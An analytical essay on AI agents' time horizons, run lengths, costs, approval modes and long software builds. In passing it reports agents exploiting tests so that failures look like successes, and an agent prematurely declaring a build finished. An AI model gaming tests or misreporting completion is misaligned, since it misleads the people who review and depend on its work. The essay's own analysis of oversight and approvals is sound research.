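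OpenAI's researchers give agents a large share of their work, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers were also delegating different tasks by October, so some of the gain may come from better choices about what to delegate.

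A logistic curve through the two October figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% success rate at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Two points are weak evidence for a curve's shape, and 16 minutes is far below their range. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arrives at similar numbers. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher.

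Those multiples probably overstate the gap, because the extrapolations infer a model's horizon from its score on a general capabilities index, and some of the tasks that employees delegate may be impossible for anyone. Naam discusses both objections. Still, a horizon of about two hours on OpenAI's own work is far shorter than a working week. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over a six-month period needed at least one human intervention.

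### Does the failure rate stay constant?

A single horizon gives the success rate at one length. To choose how long a run should be, one needs the rate at every length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Its chance of finishing a task of length *L* is then

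2^(−*L*/*h*)

and the 50% horizon *h* is its half-life. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would finish 71% of six-hour tasks, 50% of twelve-hour tasks and 25% of twenty-four-hour tasks. This is Barak and Edelman's (1 − *p*)^*H* with human time in place of steps.

The rule fitted METR's early 2025 data well, but one of its predictions has since failed. If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For the six models from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview in Metavert's table, the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. OpenAI's figures deviate in the same direction. Given that 46% of three-hour tasks succeeded, the rule predicts that 21% of six-hour tasks would, but about 35% did.

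Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and found that the rate falls as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this and withdrew his rule that the rate is constant. Agents do better than that rule predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

That conclusion may be premature, because a mix of tasks can make the failure rate seem to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 50 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and one hour on the rest. Its overall success rate drops to 50% on four-hour tasks, because it fails almost all the unsuitable ones, but doesn't reach 40% until tasks are 16 hours long. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mix of tasks with constant failure rates can always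 produce a logistic curve when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. All six models meet that condition, so their curves are compatible with a failure rate that falls, holds steady or rises as a task goes on.

Repeating the same task helps to separate these cases. If tasks differ in difficulty but the failure rate within each is constant, the task length at which an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row should be a quarter of the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding once. An analysis that Zhao cites found it to be shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, which in Zhao's model means that the failure rate rises during a task.

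The inference assumes that the first two hours of a four-hour task are as hard as a two-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on a synthetic task with two open models, and it failed. In four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt were the largest cause. Nobody has run that test on realistic software work, so the direction of any difference there is unknown.

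Whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task matters for the forecast because it affects how often an agent should start afresh. If the rate falls as the task goes on, a reset returns the agent to its riskiest stage. If the rate rises, as it might when a transcript grows long and cluttered, dividing the job and resetting the agent between parts may work better.

### A break-even model

The following model is an illustration with invented costs. It uses Ord's constant failure rate because that makes the algebra simple. One unit of cost is an hour of a professional's time. A developer has a steady supply of work and hands it to an agent in pieces that would each take a person *L* hours. Each attempt costs *r* to set up and review, whatever its length, plus *a* for every hour of work, which covers the AI itself and the checking that grows with the size of the result. The developer notices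 every failure and runs the piece again. A piece needs 2^(*L*/*h*) attempts on average, so an hour of finished work costs

(*r* + *aL*) · 2^(*L*/*h*) / *L*

Longer pieces spread the fixed review over more work, but they fail more often and waste more when they do. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

*L*(*r* + *aL*) = *rh* / ln 2

The table takes *r* as 0.25, or fifteen minutes, and *a* as 0.1.

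| 50% horizon | Best length of a piece | Chance of success | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 hours | 49% | 0.70 |
| 12 hours | 5.4 hours | 73% | 0.20 |
| 40 hours | 10.8 hours | 83% | 0.15 |
| 160 hours | 22.8 hours | 91% | 0.12 |

The agent breaks even with the professional at a horizon of about 37 minutes. At shorter horizons, its work costs more per hour than hers.

When *h* is large, the *aL* term outweighs *r*, and the best length is roughly the square root of *rh*/(*a* ln 2). Quadrupling the horizon then only about doubles the best length, as the last two rows show. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, the best length grows about threefold. A better model lets the developer assign longer pieces, but most of the improvement goes into making each piece more likely to succeed.

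Costs also change little near the best length. With a 12-hour horizon, an hour of work costs 0.25 in two-hour pieces and 0.24 in twelve-hour pieces, compared with 0.20 at the best length. A developer who prefers to check the work every two hours pays little extra, so cost alone gives her little reason to let the agent run longer. This counts against a strong version of the forecast, though the savings from using the agent at all are large.

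The strong version still fails under Hamilton's curve, which replaces *L*/*h* in the exponent with (*L*/*h*)^κ, where κ is between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of agents' costs, adds that κ doesn't depend on a model's size, so larger models fail less often without changing the shape of the curve. The best length then grows as *h* to the power κ/(1 + κ). This exponent is between 0.38 and 0.47, so the best length grows slightly more slowly than the square root of *h*. If the failure rate rose during a task, the best length would grow faster, but still more slowly than the horizon.

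Which horizon to use depends on the work. OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of 2.2 hours, at which the best piece is 1.8 hours long and an hour of work costs 0.42. GPT-6 Astra reaches 40 hours on METR's tasks, and the best piece is then 10.8 hours long. The same company could sensibly use short runs for open-ended research and overnight runs for jobs with a clear test of success.

### Failures that nobody notices

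The model understates the cost of failure. Suppose that review misses one failure in five, and that each missed failure eventually costs twice what a professional would have charged for the task. In the shop's payment code, for example, a bad fix might charge customers wrongly for a week. In the equation for the best length, these assumptions have the same effect as raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.5. With a 12-hour horizon, the best length for a piece falls from 5.4 hours to 2.7, and the cost per hour of work rises from 0.20 to 0.29.

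A developer who never finds out about failures would make the opposite mistake and choose pieces that are too long. She would think that every attempt succeeded, so an hour of work would seem to cost *r*/*L* + *a*, which keeps falling as the pieces get longer. At 40 hours the cost would seem to be 0.11, but 90% of the pieces she accepted would be faulty. Buyers can therefore select for longer runs than are good for them if the results look finished. The cheating that METR found could lead to this, because a model that exploits the tests produces failures that look like successes.

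Reruns are also less useful than the model implies. METR found that GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks and never solved another third. If an agent with this pattern solves the remaining third half the time, its first attempt succeeds on 50% of tasks. Two thirds of the tasks it fails are impossible for it, so a second attempt succeeds on only 17% of those failures. After one failure, it will often be cheaper for the developer to do the task herself, or to find out what went wrong, than to rerun the agent.

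### Memory as a substitute for long runs

In the model, the developer can cut the work anywhere. But an agent that takes over the double-charging bug partway through must first learn what earlier attempts ruled out. That effort belongs in *r*, because each piece requires it once.

If briefing a fresh agent raises *r* from fifteen minutes to an hour, the best length for a piece of work, given a 12-hour horizon, grows from 5.4 hours to 9.1, and the cost per hour of work rises from 0.20 to 0.36. Good notes bring *r* back down, which saves the developer nearly half the cost and makes shorter runs the better choice.

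The forecast's two parts, long-horizon planning and persistent state, can therefore conflict. Persistent state is useful because it lets an agent resume easily after a reset, which weakens the case for long unbroken runs. A market that follows these incentives would have agents that are reset often but keep much of their information.

### What long runs cost

Tasks at the edge of a model's ability get more expensive as they get longer. Ord calculates that, assuming a constant failure rate, a task GPT-5 finishes 99% of the time is about a seventieth as long as one it finishes half the time, and costs about a seventieth as much, or $1.43. He expects both costs to rise together as models become able to finish longer tasks, since both kinds of task lengthen in proportion, but thinks there is too little data to project how fast.

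But the price of a given task is falling, and by Anthropic's figures it is falling fastest for long tasks. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on a long-horizon coding benchmark, compared with 40% less on typical work. It gives this as one reason always-on agents have returned. The 78% figure comes from a single benchmark chosen by Anthropic, which sells the model. Cost per solved task can also fall because the AI fails less often, and in the break-even model that is a longer horizon, not a lower *a*.

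Cheaper AI lengthens runs only to the extent that their cost comes from the AI. If *a* were entirely the cost of the AI, a 78% cut in that cost would lengthen the best piece with a 12-hour horizon from 5.4 hours to 9.5. If half of *a* were human checking, which doesn't get cheaper with the model, the same cut would lengthen it to only 6.6 hours. Review can therefore limit how long runs get even when the agent costs almost nothing.

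Computing capacity limits how much agent work the whole market can run. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the amount of agent work all AI chips sold to date could run grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch expects growth to slow. If horizons grow tenfold a year and each hour of work needs the same amount of computing, the world can run fewer of the longest tasks each year. Efficiency gains like the one Anthropic reports could more than make up the difference, but companies also have short tasks to run on the same chips, and many of those earn more per unit of computing.

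### Paid projects

Unlike METR's tasks and OpenAI's records, the Remote Labor Index takes the customer into account. Introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, it tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

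Suppose a client lets an agent try first and hires a professional only if the result isn't good enough. On average, the client saves money if the attempt and its review cost less than the professional's fee multiplied by the agent's chance of success. At a 2.5% success rate, a client with a $600 project could spend at most $15 on the attempt and review. At 41.3% the limit is $248, which is enough for several hours of computing and a careful review.

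This is stronger evidence for the payoff claim than a time horizon is, because the projects had a market price before any AI attempted them. It also shows that much of the payoff is available without the traits in the forecast, because an agent can start each project with no memory of the last one, and the score doesn't reward it for aiming at anything beyond delivery.

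## Coding agents in use: Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how long people let their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, work. Time horizons don't measure this. Both companies sell these agents and chose which figures to release, but no outsider has comparable data.

### Most runs last under a minute

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could see only individual tool calls from the customers' agents, and it sampled about a million of them. In Claude Code it could follow whole sessions, so it measured run time only there, turn by turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working on a message and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

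The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Almost every percentile below the 99th also held steady, and only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

A developer who sends a hundred messages a day would see a 45-minute turn about once in ten days. But long turns make up a larger share of the agent's run time than of its turns, because one 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median ones. If the other 999 turns in a thousand lasted 45 seconds each, the long one would account for about 6% of total run time.

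Anthropic warns that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A more capable model may finish the same job sooner, as may subagents working on parts of it at the same time, while more ambitious requests lengthen turns. The company gives two possible reasons for the dip after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

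### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, runs could get much longer even without better models, as users and products allow more autonomy.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out, which is one piece of evidence for an overhang. Growing trust, more ambitious requests and gradual product improvements would all produce that pattern. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is weaker evidence of an overhang, because Anthropic released Opus 4.5 during those months and the better model may explain the change.

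Anthropic also contrasts the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, while cautioning that the two aren't directly comparable. The gap is smaller than it looks because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and an agent five times as fast as a person would do three and a half hours of human work in 42 minutes. A task at Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 49 minutes would take that agent only about ten minutes. With a 4.9-hour horizon and the same invented costs, the break-even model puts the best task length at about 3.1 hours of human work, or 38 minutes of run time. On these assumptions, the longest turns in early 2026 were already about as long as the economics justified.

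The median turn is far below all these limits, but that doesn't mean users are leaving the model's abilities unused. A developer who asks why a test failed wants an answer in under a minute. To find a capability overhang in ordinary use, we would need to know how many short turns were part of a longer job that the agent could have finished alone.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

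Anthropic interprets this as people changing how they supervise as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The company concedes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Experienced users are also a selected group, since people who distrust the tool are likely to stop using it long before their 750th session.

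Users ran more sessions without approvals as they gained experience, which fits Karnofsky's prediction that people would skip review steps once a program had proved reliable. But newcomers, who had seen little of the agent's work, also ran a fifth of their sessions without approvals.

The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Automatic approval won't remove these pauses, because the agent still needs information from someone, such as that the fix for the double-charging bug mustn't touch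 the refund rules.

When a coding agent pauses to offer a choice, the exchange counts as an intervention and interrupts the run, but the person often adds little direction of their own. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

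Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks in agents that customers built themselves. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. One likely reason for the difference is Gwern's argument about the slowest step: approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

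### Automatic approval becomes the default

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would default to "auto mode" from 14 August 2026, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October the company said that most of its other Claude apps would also default to auto mode on these plans.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call before it runs and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

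Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that users had come to approve actions out of habit. They approved 97% of permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do read some of what it shows them. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped about 17% of clearly dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and might have been more careful if they had been. Still, if Anthropic's figures are roughly right, the approvals took time and provided little control, so removing them gives up less control than Gwern's critics would fear.

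Many users had already removed permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them. By June, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Such rules can loosen control gradually, one kind of action at a time, as Karnofsky describes, but many were so broad that they let through almost any command.

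Anthropic says it wants longer runs. It says auto mode "lets Claude work autonomously for longer stretches" and makes it more practical to leave a model such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours on a large task. Nuro, a self-driving company that Anthropic names as a customer, runs research agents overnight and has finished work ready for review by morning. Anthropic also reports that adopters of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison. Teams that adopted auto mode early may already have been more productive, and splitting one large change into three pull requests raises the count without any more work getting done.

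This is selection by product default. In February, a session ran without approvals only if the user had chosen that, and experienced users chose it more often. After August, a new user's first session runs without approvals unless she changes a setting. The trait had been spreading slowly through users' choices, but a single release extended it to everyone who had kept the default, and the default can be changed back just as quickly.

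This does not show that customers demanded autonomy. Anthropic benefits when people hand over more work, and it chose the customers and figures in its announcement. It also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the classifier uses, which removed one reason to decline auto mode. Business buyers had more control. Auto mode stayed optional at first on the Enterprise plan and on cloud platforms to give administrators time to review it, and an administrator can turn it off for a whole organisation.

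### Bigger requests in Codex

OpenAI's figures mostly measure the size of the tasks people delegate. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared Codex use among individuals, people in outside organisations and OpenAI's own staff. To estimate task length, they randomly sampled 0.1% of the individual accounts that had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. For a subset of those users' requests, a language model estimated how long an experienced person would need without AI.

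Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of sampled users who sent at least one request that would take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the study, calls the estimates "directional rather than exact".

The shares count requests, whether or not Codex completed them, and don't measure how long it ran. Codex might stop working on an eight-hour request after half an hour, finished or not.

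More frequent use of Codex would raise these shares, because a user counts after one long request in the month, but it can't explain the whole rise. If all users were alike and each request had a fixed chance of being long, the one-hour figures would require 2.8 times as many requests per user in May as in December, while the eight-hour figures would require 14 times as many, so no single increase fits both. Either people began to request bigger tasks, or people with bigger tasks joined. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June, so newcomers could account for much of the change.

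Users tend to make their largest requests first. The opening message of a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour, and later messages mostly asked for narrower refinements. Users therefore give much of their direction between runs, after seeing a result.

Codex users were also still a small minority. Over four weeks, fewer than 1% of individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, compared with 17.3% in outside organisations. If a quarter of these individual Codex users made an eight-hour request, fewer than three in a thousand individual users gave Codex work of that length.

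Johnston and colleagues found faster growth in the use of skills, a form of persistent state. A skill is a saved set of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that Codex can reuse in any later session. Between 1 March and 11 June, the share of weekly users who used a skill rose from 5.4% to 26.6%. Some skills come with the product and contain nothing about the user. But much of the growth came from custom skills, which might hold a team's writing standards or the steps for a recurring report, and from plugins, which connect Codex to other software. A custom skill remains after every reset, and the user can read or delete it. It reduces the overhead of short runs, much as good notes do in the break-even model, because the user can start a fresh session without explaining the job again.

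### Seventy-one hours in a day

OpenAI's most striking figures are for the combined run time of all the agents a person uses. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. For employees at the 99th percentile, the recent average was about 71 hours a day, which OpenAI summarizes as more than 60.

A total can exceed 24 hours because overlapping runs count separately. A total of 71 hours could come from three agents working almost around the clock or from 71 agents working for an hour each. The total at the 99th percentile grew by nearly 88% from early April, which could reflect longer runs, more runs, or both.

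In one week of June, 89.3% of OpenAI's staff had at least two agents working at the same time, and 28.6% had five or more. Outside the company, only about a third of individual and organisational users ran two or more at once that week, and most of those never ran more than two.

Running several agents in parallel is often better than running one agent for longer. Suppose the developer at the online shop has ten unrelated bugs that would each take an agent two hours. One agent would need twenty hours to fix them all, while ten agents would finish in two, and she could check each fix separately. In the break-even model, costs hardly change near the best run length, so she has little reason to combine the jobs into one long run. The double-charging bug is harder to split among agents because each step depends on what the earlier steps ruled out.

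Agents also seem to do worse at the same work when it is part of a larger project. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) gave agents 32 everyday projects, some thousands of steps long, in a simulated world of 70 web applications. The best model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, and no agent finished a whole project. When Chua tested some of the subtasks in isolation, with the same scoring, agents did substantially better. This may be partly because an early mistake spoils the steps that build on it. A person can prevent that by correcting the result after each step, which favours splitting the work even where it can't run in parallel.

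Parallel work requires less long-horizon planning and persistent state. Each of the ten bug-fixing agents can have its own session, which ends when its bug is fixed, and none needs to know what the others did. But somebody has to keep track of all ten. The developer can do this herself, in her head and with a list of tickets, or she can give the job to a coordinating agent, which then has to keep going until the last bug is fixed and needs a record of every result. Total agent-hours don't distinguish between these two cases.

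### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's research staff use agents more heavily than any other group in these figures. In September, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A workday here is eight hours, so eWeek calculated that this equals 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, totalled across parallel agents and their subagents. Before June, the agents' total run time had been lower than the total time staff worked.

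The number kept rising, and The Rundown AI reports an October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. It also reports that more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents. Four agents would each have to run for more than eleven hours to reach 46 hours in total. More likely, the heaviest users run many more than four and pull up the average.

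Agent-hours measure spending as much as useful work. At list prices, the median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day. OpenAI's staff don't pay list prices, and Johnston and colleagues note that the company sets no limits on their use, so staff may well run agents on jobs that no customer would pay for. OpenAI also has a reason to publicise the total. Its *the work now within reach*, which makes the company's business case, repeats the 3.1 figure and says that usage-based pricing lets customers "spend more as they find more value". An internal survey is better evidence for the payoff claim. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents, though the question was hypothetical.

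Success rates are a better measure than run time of how much agents do alone. By October the researchers' agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, twice the share in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks involving watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those involving writing the code for running and serving models.

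With a gap that wide, a change in what researchers delegate can look like a change in the agents. If a team at first delegated only serving code and later shifted two fifths of its requests to watching training runs, its average success rate would rise from 25% to about 47% with no improvement in the model. OpenAI's researchers surely didn't shift that much, and their agents did get better models over those months, but the published averages don't separate the effect of better models from the effect of different tasks. Watching a training run also shows that a long task can need little planning, since the agent can wait for hours and respond only when a number looks wrong.

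In OpenAI's September account, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene. An agent that completes a day's work for a researcher has therefore often done so in stages, with new instructions along the way.

The researchers kept the long-range choices for themselves. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. Drexler predicted this division of labour. However, OpenAI measured output in tokens, which favours this result, because an agent can propose next month's research direction in a paragraph, while the code to test it may run to thousands of lines.

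The Rundown AI reports that the researchers interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and said that the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra had come from people. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

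Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude itself produced some of the underlying ratings, so these percentages are uncertain, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

### Longer runs, more runs or different users?

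This growth could come from longer runs, more agents running at once, or a different mix of users and tasks, and each should show up differently in the data.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | Single turns get longer | True of one turn in a thousand until January 2026, false of the median | Unclear, because the totals add runs together |
| More parallel runs | People have more agents working at once | Unclear, because Anthropic measured single turns | Common inside OpenAI, uncommon outside |
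| A changing mix | Figures move as new users and new kinds of task arrive | The longest turns got shorter as the user base doubled | Users grew fivefold, and researchers changed what they delegated |

Parallel runs must explain a large part of the growth inside OpenAI. An average of more than 24 agent-hours a day requires agents to work at the same time, but no single run has to last more than an hour. Longer runs may also have contributed, and Nuro's overnight agents show that some companies use them.

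Bigger requests don't imply longer runs either. If a new model works twice as fast, a user can hand over twice as much work and wait no longer. Run times could have risen, fallen or stayed the same while eight-hour requests to Codex increased.

The flat median in Claude Code is also ambiguous because rapid growth in users can hide longer runs among the people who have used the product longest. Suppose the agent worked for more than ten minutes in 1% of established users' turns, and this share then doubled to 2%. If an equal number of newcomers arrived in the meantime, sent as many messages and never let the agent run that long, the overall share would still be 1%. Established users matter most for the forecast because they show what newcomers may do in a year.

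This evidence partly supports the adoption claim. People are giving agents larger jobs and approving fewer steps, and the companies are building products that encourage both. The evidence for long uninterrupted runs is much weaker, and the usage data don't show how far ahead the agents' aims reach. A company could settle the question about run length by following a fixed group of users and comparing the length of turns on similar tasks. It could use the switch to auto mode on 14 August, when users who had pinned manual approval kept it and others moved over. The two groups already differed before the switch, so the company would need to compare how much each group's turns lengthened afterward.

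## Software projects that run for days: keeping the context or resetting it

The longest projects that AI companies have described in any detail are software builds lasting from a day to a few weeks. They are a good test of the forecast because they show whether a task that lasts for days needs a model whose state lasts as long. For the most part, these projects didn't need one. In the best documented project, which took two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, each of which began with no memory of the others.

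### What goes wrong in a long context

A model recalls information from its context window less accurately as the window fills up. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) calls this "context rot" and reports that it occurs in every model, though it is milder in some, and that the decline is gradual.

Part of the explanation is that current language models are transformers, which relate every token to every other. A text of *n* tokens has *n*² such pairs, so a transcript ten times as long has a hundred times as many. Anthropic argues that models capture these relationships less well as their number grows. Training data also contains more short texts than long ones, so models get less training in connecting distant parts of a text. By three o'clock in the double-charging example, the developer's remark about the unreliable test server is one line among thousands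 of lines of test output, and the agent may overlook it.

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behaviour the company calls "context anxiety".

Long contexts also require more computation because the harness resends the session at every step. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. In one unbroken session, the model reads about 500 million tokens. If the harness resets the agent every 100 steps and gives it 5,000 tokens of notes each time, the total falls to about 56 million, a ninth as much. Reusing earlier computation reduces the work of processing repeated text but doesn't eliminate it.

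### Compaction

Compaction frees space in the context window without ending the session. According to Anthropic, when the transcript approaches the window's limit, Claude Code's harness prompts the model to summarise it. The summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and omits redundant tool output. The agent then continues in a new context window containing the summary and the five files it used most recently. A lighter version deletes only the raw results of old tool calls, which the agent seldom needs again.

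The model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. If the summary of the bug fix leaves out the test server, the agent may spend the evening investigating failures unrelated to the shop's code.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) measured how much compaction and similar methods help coding agents. The study kept the agent's loop the same and compared 176 matched settings across four models, including five ways of managing the context and four window sizes. Managing the context helped more as the window got smaller, mostly by preventing the failures that occur when a transcript no longer fits. Agents kept going for longer but otherwise behaved much as before, so compaction seems to keep an agent from being cut off but do little to improve its work. The tests may have been too short to show other benefits, since most of the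 bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, one of the two test sets, take a person less than an hour to fix.

OpenAI trained GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, introduced in November 2025, specifically to work through compaction. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes it as the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". In OpenAI's internal evaluations, the model worked on tasks for more than 24 hours, with Codex compacting the session as often as needed.

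This case is the closest to the forecast, because a developer used training to select for continuing one task through many changes of context. But the evidence that it works is thin. As The Decoder noted at the time, OpenAI gave no details of the day-long workloads, and it didn't publish how often they succeeded. The new model beat its predecessor on three coding benchmarks, including one built from freelance software jobs, where it scored 79.9% against 66.3%. However, OpenAI left compaction on in every test and also let the new model think for longer, so the scores don't show what compaction added.

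### Planned resets

A planned reset discards the transcript and starts a new agent that has only what the old one left behind. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compared this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

Anthropic turned to planned resets because compaction alone had not been enough. When it gave Opus 4.5 a one-line request to build a copy of the claude.ai website, the agent failed in two ways. Early on, it tried to build everything at once, ran out of context halfway through a feature, and had to guess in the next session what had happened. Later in the project, it would start a new session, see that much of the site existed, and declare the job finished.

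Anthropic's remedy works as follows:

1. The first session turns the request into a list of features, more than 200 for the website, and marks every one as failing. It also writes a start-up script and a progress file, and saves a first version of the project in git, a program that records every change to a set of files.
2. Each later session reads the progress file and the git history to find out where the work stands.
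3. It then works on one feature at a time.
4. Before it ends, it leaves the code in working order, saves the changes in git and updates the progress file.

Working on one feature at a time deals with the first kind of failure. The feature list deals with the second, because if 120 features are still failing, the agent running the session can see that the website isn't finished.

After compaction, the agent keeps a shortened version of its history, including any confusion in it. A reset clears the confusion but loses whatever the old agent didn't write down. Anthropic adds that resets complicate the harness, use extra tokens and slow the work down.

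### A browser, a compiler and a rewrite

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments from January 2026 at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Hundreds of agents worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. In another experiment, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one software framework to another. The result passed the company's early checks but still needed careful review. Lin doesn't report what either project cost.

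Cursor first gave all its agents equal status and had them use locks to claim tasks in a shared file. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. A second version without locks was more robust, but agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor then gave agents different roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, workers each finish one task without thinking about the rest, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The next cycle starts fresh. Only the planners need a view of the whole project, but Lin reports that the system still needs periodic fresh starts "to combat drift and tunnel vision".

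Producing a million lines of code doesn't show that the code is good. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had agents build a C compiler. The compiler is better evidence because tests can show whether it compiles programs correctly. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

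Carlini's harness is a loop of a few lines of code that starts a new session whenever the last one ends. Each session runs in a fresh container, an isolated computing environment, with no context from earlier work. The agent claims a task by writing a small text file, works on it, merges its changes with those of the other agents and releases the claim. No agent coordinates the others, and most pick the next most obvious problem. An agent that gets stuck on a bug often keeps a running list of failed approaches, which the next session on the double-charging bug would need.

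The average session cost about $10. Even if all 16 agents worked around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours, so the two weeks of progress accumulated over short sessions.

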